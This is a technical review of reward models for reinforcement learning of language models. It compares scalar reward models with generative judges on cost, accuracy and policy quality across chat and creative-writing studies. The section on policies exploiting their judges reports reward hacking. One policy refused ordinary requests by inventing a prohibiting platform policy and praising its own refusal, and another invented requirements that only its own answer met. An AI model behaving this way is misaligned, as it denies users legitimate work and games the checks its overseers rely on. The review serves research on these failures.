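Training on groups therefore requires score differences that reflect quality, but a scalar model will almost always give two responses different scores, even when they are equally good.

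### The cost of judging

The strongest practical argument for a scalar model is that it uses less compute. Suppose one training step uses 128 prompts with 8 responses each. A scalar model needs 1,024 short passes, one per response. A judge that compares every pair makes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 comparisons per prompt, or 3,584 in all, and writes text for each.

| Method | Judgments per prompt | Judgments per step | Output of each judgment |
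|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 8 | 1,024 | One number |
| Generative model scoring each response alone | 8 | 1,024 | Written critique and score |
| Comparison with one fixed reference | 8 | 1,024 | Written comparison |
| Comparison with one response from the group, in both orders | 14 | 1,792 | Written comparison |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 | 2,688 | Written comparison |
| Every pair once | 28 | 3,584 | Written comparison |
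| Every pair in both orders | 56 | 7,168 | Written comparison |

Some developers judge each pair in both orders because a judge may favour whichever response comes first. The number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the group size, so Nemotron-Cascade 2, with groups of 16, needed 120 comparisons per prompt.

Comparison methods that need fewer judgments have their own weaknesses. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes choosing one response at random as a "pivot" and comparing the other seven with it in both orders, which gives the 14 judgments in the table. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, points out that such rewards depend on what each output is compared with. A fixed reference can also become so easy to beat that every response wins, and if the judge reports only wins and losses, all the rewards are then equal.

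A scalar model generates no text, so the number of judgments is a poor measure of the time they take. Song and colleagues measured the difference in time with three reward models, all built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained on the same data and hardware.

| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the policy | Scoring time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
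| Generative, scoring each response alone | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
| Generative, comparing pairs | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

Pairwise comparison nearly tripled policy training time, whereas writing a critique and score for each response lengthened it by only 24%. The generative models also took longer to train, but a developer only has to train one once and can then reuse it. Song and colleagues published theirs, so a developer who doesn't want to train a reward model can download either a generative or a scalar one.

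The scalar model was also the least accurate. In a separate comparison on the same 21,000 preference pairs, it averaged 71.6% on two benchmarks, against 77.1% for the generative model that scored responses individually and 77.7% for one that compared pairs. If the higher accuracy leads to a better policy, it may justify the extra hours.

Yang and colleagues tested single scores against pairwise comparisons for their research reports, using a general LLM judge rather than a scalar model. Training took 11.5 hours with single scores, 88.6 hours with all pairs, and 59.7 hours with one knockout tournament per prompt. The tournament was slower than single scoring even though it needed only seven judgments per prompt instead of eight, probably because each comparison involves two long reports and later rounds have to wait for earlier ones.

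At that point in training, the policies trained on single scores averaged 39.0 on a benchmark of research reports, while the policy trained on all pairs scored 46.3 and the best tournament version scored 52.3. The same language model supplied the rewards and graded the benchmark, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences. After further training, the best single-score method reached 50.7, about the same as the 50.6 for the policy trained on all pairs.

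Comparing responses in pairs doesn't always justify the extra computation. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on picking the best of four responses. Comparing every pair used 2.4 times as many tokens (pieces of text) as scoring each response alone, and produced worse choices. A smaller trial with GPT-5 had the same outcome.

A judge that reasons can need as much computing power as the policy. Liu and colleagues capped the policy's responses at 2,048 tokens but let the judge write up to 4,096 about each one. They used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. A scalar model would have freed much of the judge's share.

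Generative reward models may not need that much computation, because many judgments are easy. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a generative reward model answer several times without lengthy reasoning, and asks for step-by-step reasoning only if fewer than 80% of the answers agree. About 58% of the benchmark samples needed no long reasoning. The saving is smaller than that figure suggests, because the quick answers also take computing power. Open-ended chat may also produce less agreement than reasoning benchmarks do.

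### The limits of a single number

Anyone who uses a reward function assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, as Zeng and colleagues explain. Completeness means that every pair of responses can be ranked, even a limerick and a sonnet that a reader considers too different to compare. Transitivity means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The pooled votes of the three people in the earlier example are not transitive, because they form a cycle.

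Switching to pairwise judging doesn't avoid the limits of a scalar score, because the training loop still needs one reward per response. Suppose most judges prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, all by the same margin. Each answer wins one comparison and loses one, so all three get the same win rate. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the votes would also be equal. Neither kind of reward gives the policy any information about the disagreement.

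A single number also averages over people with different tastes. Suppose 70% of users always prefer a brief reply and 30% always prefer a detailed one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices will score the brief reply ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher. It would learn the same gap if every user chose the brief reply 70% of the time. Users who always prefer one kind of reply might be better served by a model that offers both kinds, but the developer cannot tell from the score which case applies.

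Reinforcement learning can then turn a majority preference into a nearly universal behaviour. Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the ideal policy under the drift penalty:

probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

If the starting model writes brief and detailed replies equally often and the drift penalty has a strength β of 1, the trained policy writes brief replies 70% of the time, matching the users. If β is 0.1, it writes them 99.98% of the time. Liu and colleagues used no drift penalty by default because they found it did not improve performance. A judge whose verdicts follow the majority would create the same problem.

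Strong optimization also exposes errors in the reward model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes this to the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^511 sequences of 100 tokens, and a preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of them. As the policy changes, its responses become less like those in the dataset, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Small changes in wording can alter its scores substantially.

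Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that the training reward kept rising while a more reliable evaluator's scores began to fall. Liu and colleagues have since found the same pattern with newer judges that score without reasoning, and that policies also learned to exploit judges that reason. Over-optimization is therefore a reason to distrust any learned reward, not only a scalar one.

These arguments show that a scalar model is convenient, but they do not show that one is necessary, and DeepSeek-V4 does without one. A team with few machines could still reasonably choose a scalar model to save time, if the resulting policy is nearly as good.

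## Controlled experiments on general chat: scalar models, judges and verifiers compared

Controlled experiments, unlike the published recipes, train copies of one model in the same way and change only the reward or only the prompts. Several teams ran such experiments on general chat in 2026. Scalar reward models clearly beat verifiers, and the better judges usually beat scalar models, though often by small margins and with much more computation.

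### Scalar models against verifiers

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the reward. They trained each starting model with the same algorithm for 15 passes over 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly on science and engineering) or open-ended chat requests. A rule-based verifier checked the mathematics answers, and a small model trained to compare answers checked the answers to the web questions. The scalar model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from the same family as the checkpoint that Amazon used for Rufus-Air. It scored whole responses without being given the correct answer.

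The team measured chat quality with Arena-Hard and with AlpacaEval 2, a similar LLM-judged benchmark that corrects for response length. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Prompts and reward | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen3-4B-Base, Arena-Hard | Qwen3-4B-Base, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 20.8 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 27.2 | 23.3 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
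| Web questions, verifier | 25.0 | 23.0 | 65.9 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics, scalar model | 31.4 | 29.9 | 65.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, scalar model | – | – | 73.7 | 47.8 |
| Chat, scalar model | 45.9 | 35.1 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

The Llama results are the easiest to interpret because that model could already hold a conversation. Training with verifiers left its Arena-Hard score almost unchanged, while training on chat prompts with the scalar model raised it by 19.9 points. Most of that gain came from changing the prompts. Replacing the verifier with the scalar model on the same mathematics problems raised the score by 4.2 points, and replacing those problems with chat prompts added another 14.5. A verifier could not have scored responses to the chat prompts, but the team did not test an LLM judge as a reward, so the experiment does not show that a scalar model is necessary.

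The Qwen results do not necessarily contradict this, even though verifiers raised the Arena-Hard score by almost 40 points. Much of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been trained as a chat assistant, and about a quarter of its Arena-Hard responses ran on until they hit the length limit. After training on mathematics with a verifier, only 3% did. More training of the same kind added little. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained from the same base model on 46 times as many web questions, scored 65.0.

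Longer answers explain at most part of the scalar model's advantage. The Qwen model trained on chat wrote a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval, against about 440 for the models trained with verifiers. But it still led the mathematics-trained model on Arena-Hard by 77.0 to 62.8 after adjusting for length and formatting.

Training with the scalar model on chat prompts also improved mathematics scores. The chat-trained Qwen model scored 79.2 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, against 79.8 for the model trained on mathematics with a verifier. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. On the harder AIME problems, the verifier-trained model led slightly, 14.3 to 11.7. These were small models that answered without extended reasoning, so the results may not be as close in the long training runs where verifiers have been most useful.

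### Combining a verifier with a scalar score

A developer who wants a model to be good at both mathematics and chat can train it on a mix of prompts. Yin and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on half mathematics and half chat prompts. In one version, the scalar model scored everything. In the other, a verifier scored the mathematics and the scalar model scored the chat, with the scalar scores divided by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale of 0 to 1.

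| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed prompts, scalar model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed prompts, verifier for mathematics and scalar model for chat | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat with scalar model | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with scalar model, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

The verifier's advantage on MATH500 in the mixed runs is close to noise, since a second run of the all-scalar version scored 80.6. The verifier lowered the AlpacaEval score by more than it raised the MATH500 score. Training on mathematics first and chat second gave the best mathematics score of any 4-billion-parameter run, which somewhat supports recipes such as Rufus-Air that leave RLHF until last. However, the two-stage runs had twice as much training, so the order may not explain all of the improvement.

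A hybrid can also give one response both kinds of score. Adding the two is risky because a fluent wrong answer could outscore a clumsy right one, and *Tülu 3* found the sum noisier than the check alone. HERO, the method in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao et al., 2025), first uses a verifier to separate right answers from wrong ones, then uses the scalar score to rank responses only within each group. The policy can therefore learn even from a problem on which every response is wrong. HERO was designed for mathematical reasoning and needs a verifier, so it doesn't solve the problem of scoring open-ended chat.

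RLBFF, the NVIDIA work mentioned earlier, converts people's written feedback into principles with yes-or-no answers, such as whether code is readable. It then trains a reward model to decide whether a response satisfies a given principle. This applies a verifier's narrow questions to chat, but a model still has to answer them.

### Judges against scalar models

The most favourable results for judges come from *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a study led by researchers at Meta. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that could already reason and chat, on mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. Before this training, the model averaged 35.2% on five mathematics competitions. Training with the best of three scalar models raised the average to 36.1%, and training with a 32-billion-parameter judge raised it to 43.4%. Training with a rule-based verifier that had the correct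 answers raised it to only 35.7%, because such programs often fail to match complicated expressions that are equivalent. When the training problems had simple answers, the verifier raised the average to 39.6%, but a judge with the same answers raised it to 40.9%.

Some judges did no better than scalar models. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge, the policy averaged 35.7%, lower than with two of the three scalar models. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, reached 38.8% when judging its own responses. Unlike the Llama model, it writes out extended reasoning before it decides.

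The team ran the chat experiment without a verifier, training the same policy on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In one version, an untrained copy of Qwen3-1.7B compared the policy's responses in pairs and scored both from 0 to 10. In the others, the reward came from one of two public scalar models with 8 billion parameters, Skywork or Athene.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, reasoning on | Arena-Hard v2 hard prompts, reasoning on | AlpacaEval 2, reasoning off | Arena-Hard v2 hard prompts, reasoning off |
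|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5 | 6.4 | 27.8 | 3.1 |
| Athene scalar model | 38.0 | 4.3 | 37.7 | 3.9 |
| Skywork scalar model | 43.0 | 6.0 | 34.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 43.9 | 8.5 | 41.4 | 6.0 |

The judge led in all four columns, but in reasoning mode it beat Skywork on AlpacaEval by less than a point, and Athene stayed ahead on creative writing. The results on hard prompts are more persuasive, because there the judge raised the score in reasoning mode while both scalar models lowered it.

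*RUBRIC-ARROW* compares scalar models with rubrics. It trains one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to apply it, both starting from Qwen3-8B. It then trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with several rewards. On AlpacaEval with the length correction, the trained model's score rose from 36.2 to 45.6 with a Skywork scalar model and to 49.3 with the rubric model. Without the correction, the two rewards gave almost the same score, 50.5 and 50.9 respectively.

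Not every model that writes out its judgments had this advantage. With the length correction, the policy from RM-R1, a reward model that reasons before deciding, scored 42.7, and the policy from RIFL, another rubric method, scored 42.4. Both scored lower than the policy from Skywork.

The same paper compares reward models by using them to choose pairs for DPO. The table reports the average of four scores from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, with and without adjustments for length or style.

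| Source of the preferences | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 |
| Prompted LLM judge | 39.4 |
| ArmoRM scalar model | 43.2 |
| Skywork scalar model | 47.9 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 50.7 |

The prompted judge made the policy slightly worse. A developer who replaces a scalar model with an untrained judge could therefore lose quality, even though a trained rubric model did better than both scalar models. The comparison is less controlled than it looks, because the scores for both scalar models and the prompted judge come from earlier papers. The Skywork model is also the 2024 version, older than the one in the Meta study.

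These comparisons use reward models trained on different data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, removed most of that difference by training a scalar model and a generative model from the same Llama model on the same 40,500 preference labels from HelpSteer3. They then used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The generative model compared each response with one other response from the policy, and the reward was the probability it gave to the first being better.

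Training with an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model raised the policy's AlpacaEval score from 27.4 to 33.2, while training with a generative one of the same size raised it to 35.8. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, the policy trained with the scalar model scored slightly higher, 49.8 to 48.3. The generative model was much more accurate at choosing the better of two existing responses, but most of that advantage disappeared during training.

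Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to how the judgment is turned into a reward. A model that reasons before it answers is usually nearly certain, so its probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. A response that is barely better then earns almost the same reward as one that is far better. They instead compared each response with several fixed reference responses and counted its wins. A response that beats six of eight references gets a higher reward than one that beats five, even if the model was certain in every comparison.

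Counting wins raised the AlpacaEval score to 39.4, and a majority vote of eight judgments per comparison raised it to 41.3. The WildBench score with voting was 59.8. These gains required many more judgments. The generative model also had an advantage because it was trained on people's written explanations of their preferences, while the scalar model was trained only on the labels.

### Policies that exploit their judges

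Liu and colleagues found that a judge's scores kept rising while the policy trained on them got worse. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges on its grades of example responses, used those judges to supply the reward for training policies, and then had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies. This setup measures how far a policy has learned to exploit its judge, as long as gpt-oss-120b is itself reliable.

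The first group of judges scored responses without reasoning. Most of the policies eventually earned close to the maximum reward from the judge that trained them. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell for every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though with larger judges they peaked higher and fell later. Neither a penalty for drifting from the starting model nor rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b solved the problem. These judges resemble scalar reward models because they output only a score, but they learned from numerical grades rather than preference pairs. The study did not train a conventional scalar model for comparison.

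The second group of judges was trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. This time, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising along with the reward, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the responses, they found that training had not been the success these scores suggested.

A Llama policy trained with one of these judges learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked to write at least 350 words about habits that help a person succeed, it replied that the platform's policy prohibited writing text. It then made up a policy that banned exactly this request and added an assessment that praised the refusal. The researchers found the same strategy in all of the roughly 100 responses they inspected. They rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b to target this strategy, but it still gave the responses high marks.

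The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policy scored 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs, scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to the 86.8% of OpenAI's o3. It had learned to invent extra requirements that only its own response met. Policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

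Policies trained with ordinary judges and those trained with reasoning judges all learned to exploit their judges. The exploits found with ordinary judges were easy to detect because a stronger judge gave them lower scores. Those found with reasoning judges also scored well with the stronger judge, so the benchmark scores did not reveal them. When judges learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating gpt-oss-120b, the resulting exploits were again easy to detect with the stronger judge.

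*RUBRIC-ARROW* includes a milder test of a real scalar model, Skywork. For 100 WildBench prompts, each reward model chose the best of several responses, and a stronger model graded the choice. More candidates should lead to better choices, but those of Skywork and an earlier rubric model began to get worse beyond eight candidates, while the new rubric model's choices kept improving. This test involves no training, so a policy that can search for weaknesses over hundreds of steps would put any of these models under much more pressure.

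### Benchmark accuracy and the quality of trained policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of existing responses. RewardBench 2 is harder than its predecessor, which NVIDIA used for Nemotron-Cascade, because most of its tests ask for the best of four responses. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was the highest-ranked public model on RewardBench 2 at the time of the Meta study. But Skywork barely improved the policy in that study's mathematics experiment, and the Athene model produced a better policy than Skywork in chat without reasoning. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* notes that Malik and colleagues, who created RewardBench 2, had also found that the highest-scoring reward model does not always produce a good policy.

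*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists ArmoRM's accuracy on the original RewardBench as 90.4%, the highest of all the scalar and generative models it compares. The rubric model from *RUBRIC-ARROW* scores 78.6%, but it led to a better policy than ArmoRM when the two selected preference pairs for DPO, by 50.7 to 43.2. The ranking of reward models also depends on the benchmark. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a model from content, ArmoRM scores 67.7%, while the generative model trained in *RIGHTDIFF* reaches 76.1%.

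Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested the link more systematically, using creative writing. They trained Qwen3 judges of five sizes, each in one version that answered A or B immediately and another that reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes on stories, labelled the training data for the smaller judges and later rated the policies.

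The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. The same pattern appeared within a single judge's training, where a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

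Liu and colleagues give a similar example. Their 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than their 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But gpt-oss-120b's scores fell for the policy trained with the larger judge and rose for the policy trained with the smaller one.

As with Amazon's HelpSteer3 prompts, the link may be weak partly because the policy's responses differ from those in the benchmark. The Meta study tested this on mathematics by training its 32-billion-parameter judge on responses from three different models. With an untrained judge, the policy averaged 41.9%. Training the judge on the policy's own responses raised that average to 43.4%. Training it on responses from other models made it more accurate on similar responses, but lowered the policy's average to 41.1% or 40.4%.

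Benchmark accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose one reward model makes scattered errors on 20% of pairs, and another is wrong on only 10% but always overrates responses that praise themselves. The second is more accurate on the benchmark, but a policy trained against it can learn to exploit that consistent error by praising itself in every response.

### Why LLM judges score these experiments

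The main chat results in all these studies come from LLM judges. Programs cannot score the responses, and human comparisons would take a long time. Yin and colleagues' main results cover 12 models. Each model needs 805 comparisons for AlpacaEval and two for each of the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, which makes more than 21,000 in total. Testing several versions of each model would require several times as many.

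Changing the judge can considerably change the size of an effect. Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, then repeated three of the tests with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scalar model trained on chat still beat both verifiers, but its Arena-Hard lead over the mathematics verifier shrank from 15.2 points to 7.7. The scalar model's advantage therefore looks reliable, but the size of that advantage does not.

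A bigger concern is that an evaluator may give higher ratings to policies trained with a judge like itself. Liu's team found that reasoning judges produced the higher-rated policies, using an evaluator that also reasons. Raychev's team usually found the opposite with an evaluator that answers immediately, and they raise this possibility about their own result. When they used a different, larger Qwen model to compare 80 pairs of responses, it chose the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge in 42, which is close to chance.

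The same bias could inflate the judges' lead over scalar models, because a policy trained by an LLM judge learns to produce what such judges rate highly. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super did better with an AI judge than with human voters, so AI and human ratings can differ.

Scores computed by programs avoid this problem, though they don't cover everything people want from chat, such as kind or interesting answers. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, the policy followed every instruction in 72.5% of IFEval prompts before reinforcement learning, 72.3% after training with the Skywork model, and 76.2% after training with the rubric model. This is good evidence that rubrics help with explicit instructions, and it agrees with NVIDIA's experience that training with a scalar reward can lead a model to follow them less well.

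### Whether scalar models win at equal compute

Training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same eight GPUs took Yin and colleagues 2.6 hours with the mathematics verifier and 3.3 hours with the scalar model on chat prompts. This small difference in time is unlikely to explain the scalar model's advantage of 15 to 31 points on chat.

None of the studies gave a scalar model and a judge the same amount of computation. The table shows AlpacaEval scores alongside the work each judge did. The scores are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different policies and evaluators.

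| Study | Judge's work for each response | Best scalar model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (RRC), probability as reward | One comparison | 33.2 | 35.8 |
| Wang and colleagues (RRC), counting wins with votes | Eight comparisons with each of several references | 33.2 | 41.3 |
| *RUBRIC-ARROW* | One written judgment, using a rubric written for the prompt | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, reasoning off | Seven written comparisons | 37.7 | 41.4 |

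The judge in the last row doesn't necessarily use less compute than the scalar models, even though it has 1.7 billion parameters and they have 8 billion. It makes 56 comparisons per prompt, while a scalar model gives eight scores, and for each comparison it also has to process a second response and generate its reasoning.

The scalar model beats some weaker judges and almost certainly uses less computation. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*'s reinforcement-learning experiment, the Skywork policy beat the RIFL policy on AlpacaEval with and without the length correction, and RIFL has to write out a rubric and judgments. The Skywork policy also roughly matched RM-R1 on the average of all the paper's measures, at 63.0 against 63.2. The smallest version of RM-R1 took about three to four minutes to judge 100 samples.

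A fair test of scalar models against the best judges would give both the same training time. Pairwise comparison nearly tripled the training time in the test by Song and colleagues, so their scalar run could have continued for almost three times as long or used more responses per prompt. Extra training might improve the policy, or it might only give the policy more time to exploit the reward model. A larger scalar model might not help much either. Yin and colleagues found that Skywork models with 3 and 4 billion parameters matched the 8-billion-parameter model on Arena-Hard, although they were about 7 points behind on AlpacaEval.

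## Experiments on creative writing and style

Creative writing is harder to reward than general chat, because readers disagree about which story is better and no outside fact can settle it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, had three people annotate each of 350 creative-writing samples and kept only the 207 on which the annotators agreed. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, asked three professional annotators to compare 500 pairs of stories. All three chose the same story in 70.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Readers therefore share some taste, but a reward model has to learn it from labels that often conflict.

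### Predicting which story readers prefer

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) takes its preference data from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in reply to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. Raw vote counts favor earlier stories, which have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair of stories only if the more popular one was posted later and had clearly more votes. The more popular story was the longer one in 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

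Without the length correction, a small scalar model trained on more than a million pairs reached 70% accuracy and strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. With the corrected data, the best scalar model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs, as did a generative model that answered only "A" or "B". The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and three small open models scored between 58% and 66%.

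Training the generative model to reason before answering lowered its accuracy to 72%. The reasoning examples it learned from came from GPT-4.1, which agreed with the voters only 70% of the time, so the model may have picked up GPT-4.1's preferences along with its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues also found that story-writing models usually turned out better when trained with judges that answered without reasoning first.

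The scalar model was much less reliable on stories written by language models. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and used the scalar model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd-workers preferred its best story 57% of the time and its worst 41% of the time, a small gap for stories ranked first and last out of 64. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The 64 stories may have been too similar to separate, or the crowd-workers may not share the taste of Reddit voters.

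Two teams at Alibaba built their own tests. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,036 pairs of mostly Chinese texts, including essays, workplace copy and literary pieces. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of story continuations, and professional screenwriters chose the better one in each pair. The table shows agreement with the human choice.

| Test | Trained scalar model | Trained generative model | Best untrained judge |
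|---|---|---|---|
| *LitBench*, Reddit votes | 78% | 78% | 73% |
| *Writing-Zero*, creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% | 53.0% |
| *Rewarding Creativity*, screenwriters | 54.1% | 68.3% | 62.0% |

Differences in training data probably explain much of this pattern. In *LitBench*, both kinds of model learned from the same pairs and tied. Jia's team trained its scalar model on 200,000 pairs but its generative model on about 10,000. The screenwriters labelled only about 4,000 training pairs, which may be too few for a scalar model to learn from. The generative model also learned to imitate reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about some of those pairs, which a scalar model cannot do.

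The three tests show that agreement with one group of readers is weak evidence of agreement with another. They do not directly measure how far experts and crowds disagree, because they used different stories.

Later results are mixed too. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues tested several reward models on *LitBench* in October 2026. UltraRM-13B, an older general-purpose scalar model, scored 69.8%. The best generative model the team trained scored 69.6%, even though its training data included *LitBench* pairs. On a second benchmark of writing quality, the generative model scored 65.2% and UltraRM-13B scored 59.1%.

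Accuracy on general benchmarks did not predict either result well. CE-RM-4B, another public reward model, scored 79.5% on RM-Bench but only 57.4% on LitBench. UltraRM did better on LitBench than on RM-Bench, where it scored 57.2%.

### Writing-Zero

Jia and colleagues found that a less accurate reward model can train a better writing model. They started with about 30,000 pairs of writing samples from Alibaba's own preference data. They scored both texts in each pair with a scalar model and kept roughly 10,000 pairs in which the preferred text scored well and much higher than the other.

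For 1,000 of these pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote principles for judging the two texts, a critique and a score for each. Claude tended to favour whichever text came first, so the team had it judge each pair in both orders. They kept the 500 pairs on which Claude agreed with the human label both times and trained Qwen3-32B-Base to imitate those judgments.

Reinforcement learning then improved the model's judgments. The model received a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred text at least two points higher than the other, proportionally less for a smaller lead (0.25 for a lead of 0.5), and −1 for scoring it lower. The finished reward model writes its principles and critique, then gives each text a score from 0 to 10.

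To train the writer, the team devised a method called bootstrapped relative policy optimization. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, and the reward model compares each one with a reference picked at random from the group. A response gets an advantage of +1 if it scores higher than the reference and −1 otherwise, with no further adjustment for the group's mean or standard deviation. The reference improves along with the policy, unlike a fixed one.

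A random reference may still be unusually good or bad, and then nearly all the responses get the same advantage. The code discards a prompt if the average advantage is above 0.6 or below −0.6. With 16 responses, 12 wins and 4 losses give an average of (12 − 4)/16 = 0.5, so the code keeps the prompt. Thirteen wins and 3 losses give 0.625, so the code discards it.

The team trained one copy of Qwen3-32B-Base this way, producing Writing-Zero, and another with the scalar model and GRPO. Early in training, some of the second policy's responses turned into gibberish. Its responses were also about 45% longer on average than Writing-Zero's, and its explanations of how well it had met the request were seven times as long. Even so, the second policy scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, while Writing-Zero scored 8.29. On the team's own test, Writing-Zero scored higher, 3.84 to 2.83.

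The training method changed along with the reward model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reward model's effect. The team's own test also used scores from another scalar model, although the team reports that those scores matched human judgments well.

The scalar reward did much better when training started from a model that could already write. The team again trained two policies, one with each reward, and people compared their responses to 166 prompts. They preferred the policy trained with the generative reward in 28 cases and the one trained with the scalar reward in 18, and called the other 120 ties. That difference could easily be due to chance. The policy trained with the generative reward clearly beat the starting model, with 47 wins, 13 losses and 106 ties.

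### Stories for screenwriters

*Rewarding Creativity* provides stronger human evidence for a generative reward. Its policy, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model further trained on stories, receives character profiles, the plot so far and an outline, then writes the next part. The generative reward model discusses qualities such as coherence, originality and consistency of character before choosing between two continuations. As in Writing-Zero, the reward is +1 if a response beats another drawn from its group and −1 if it does not.

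People compared the resulting stories on 300 new prompts. They preferred the policy trained with the generative reward model in 66.8% of comparisons, and the one trained with standard GRPO and a scalar reward model in 20.9%. The team had also changed the weighting of training samples in the generative run, which could explain part of that lead. With the same weighting in the scalar run, people still preferred the generative version in 62.7% of comparisons.

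However, the scalar model was a weak baseline. It agreed with the screenwriters on only 54.1% of pairs, little better than chance. A scalar model trained on tens of thousands of votes from readers, like the one in *LitBench*, might have narrowed the gap.

### Rewarding the judge's reasons

A judge can pick the better text for a bad reason. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt asked for advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that people preferred. The other response broke the limit and never named the app. In its explanation, o3 identified both faults, while o3-mini cited the preferred response's emoji and clear labels. A policy trained with a judge like o3-mini could learn to add emoji and ignore the limit.

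To discourage this, the team broke people's written explanations into separate reasons and trained a generative reward model to list its own reasons before its verdict. Another language model matches the two lists, and each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason. The judge's reward is

reward = average precision of its reasons × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Average precision is higher when matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose people gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the matching reasons had come first and second, the average precision would have been 0.5.

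The team then used the judge to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen policy. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, the policy scored 41.12% after supervised training on example responses. It scored 62.00% after reinforcement learning with a judge trained only on its verdicts, and 69.08% with the judge trained on its reasons as well. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came without rewarding the judge's reasons. The team did not train a policy with a scalar reward model, so the results do not show how much of the gain required a generative one.

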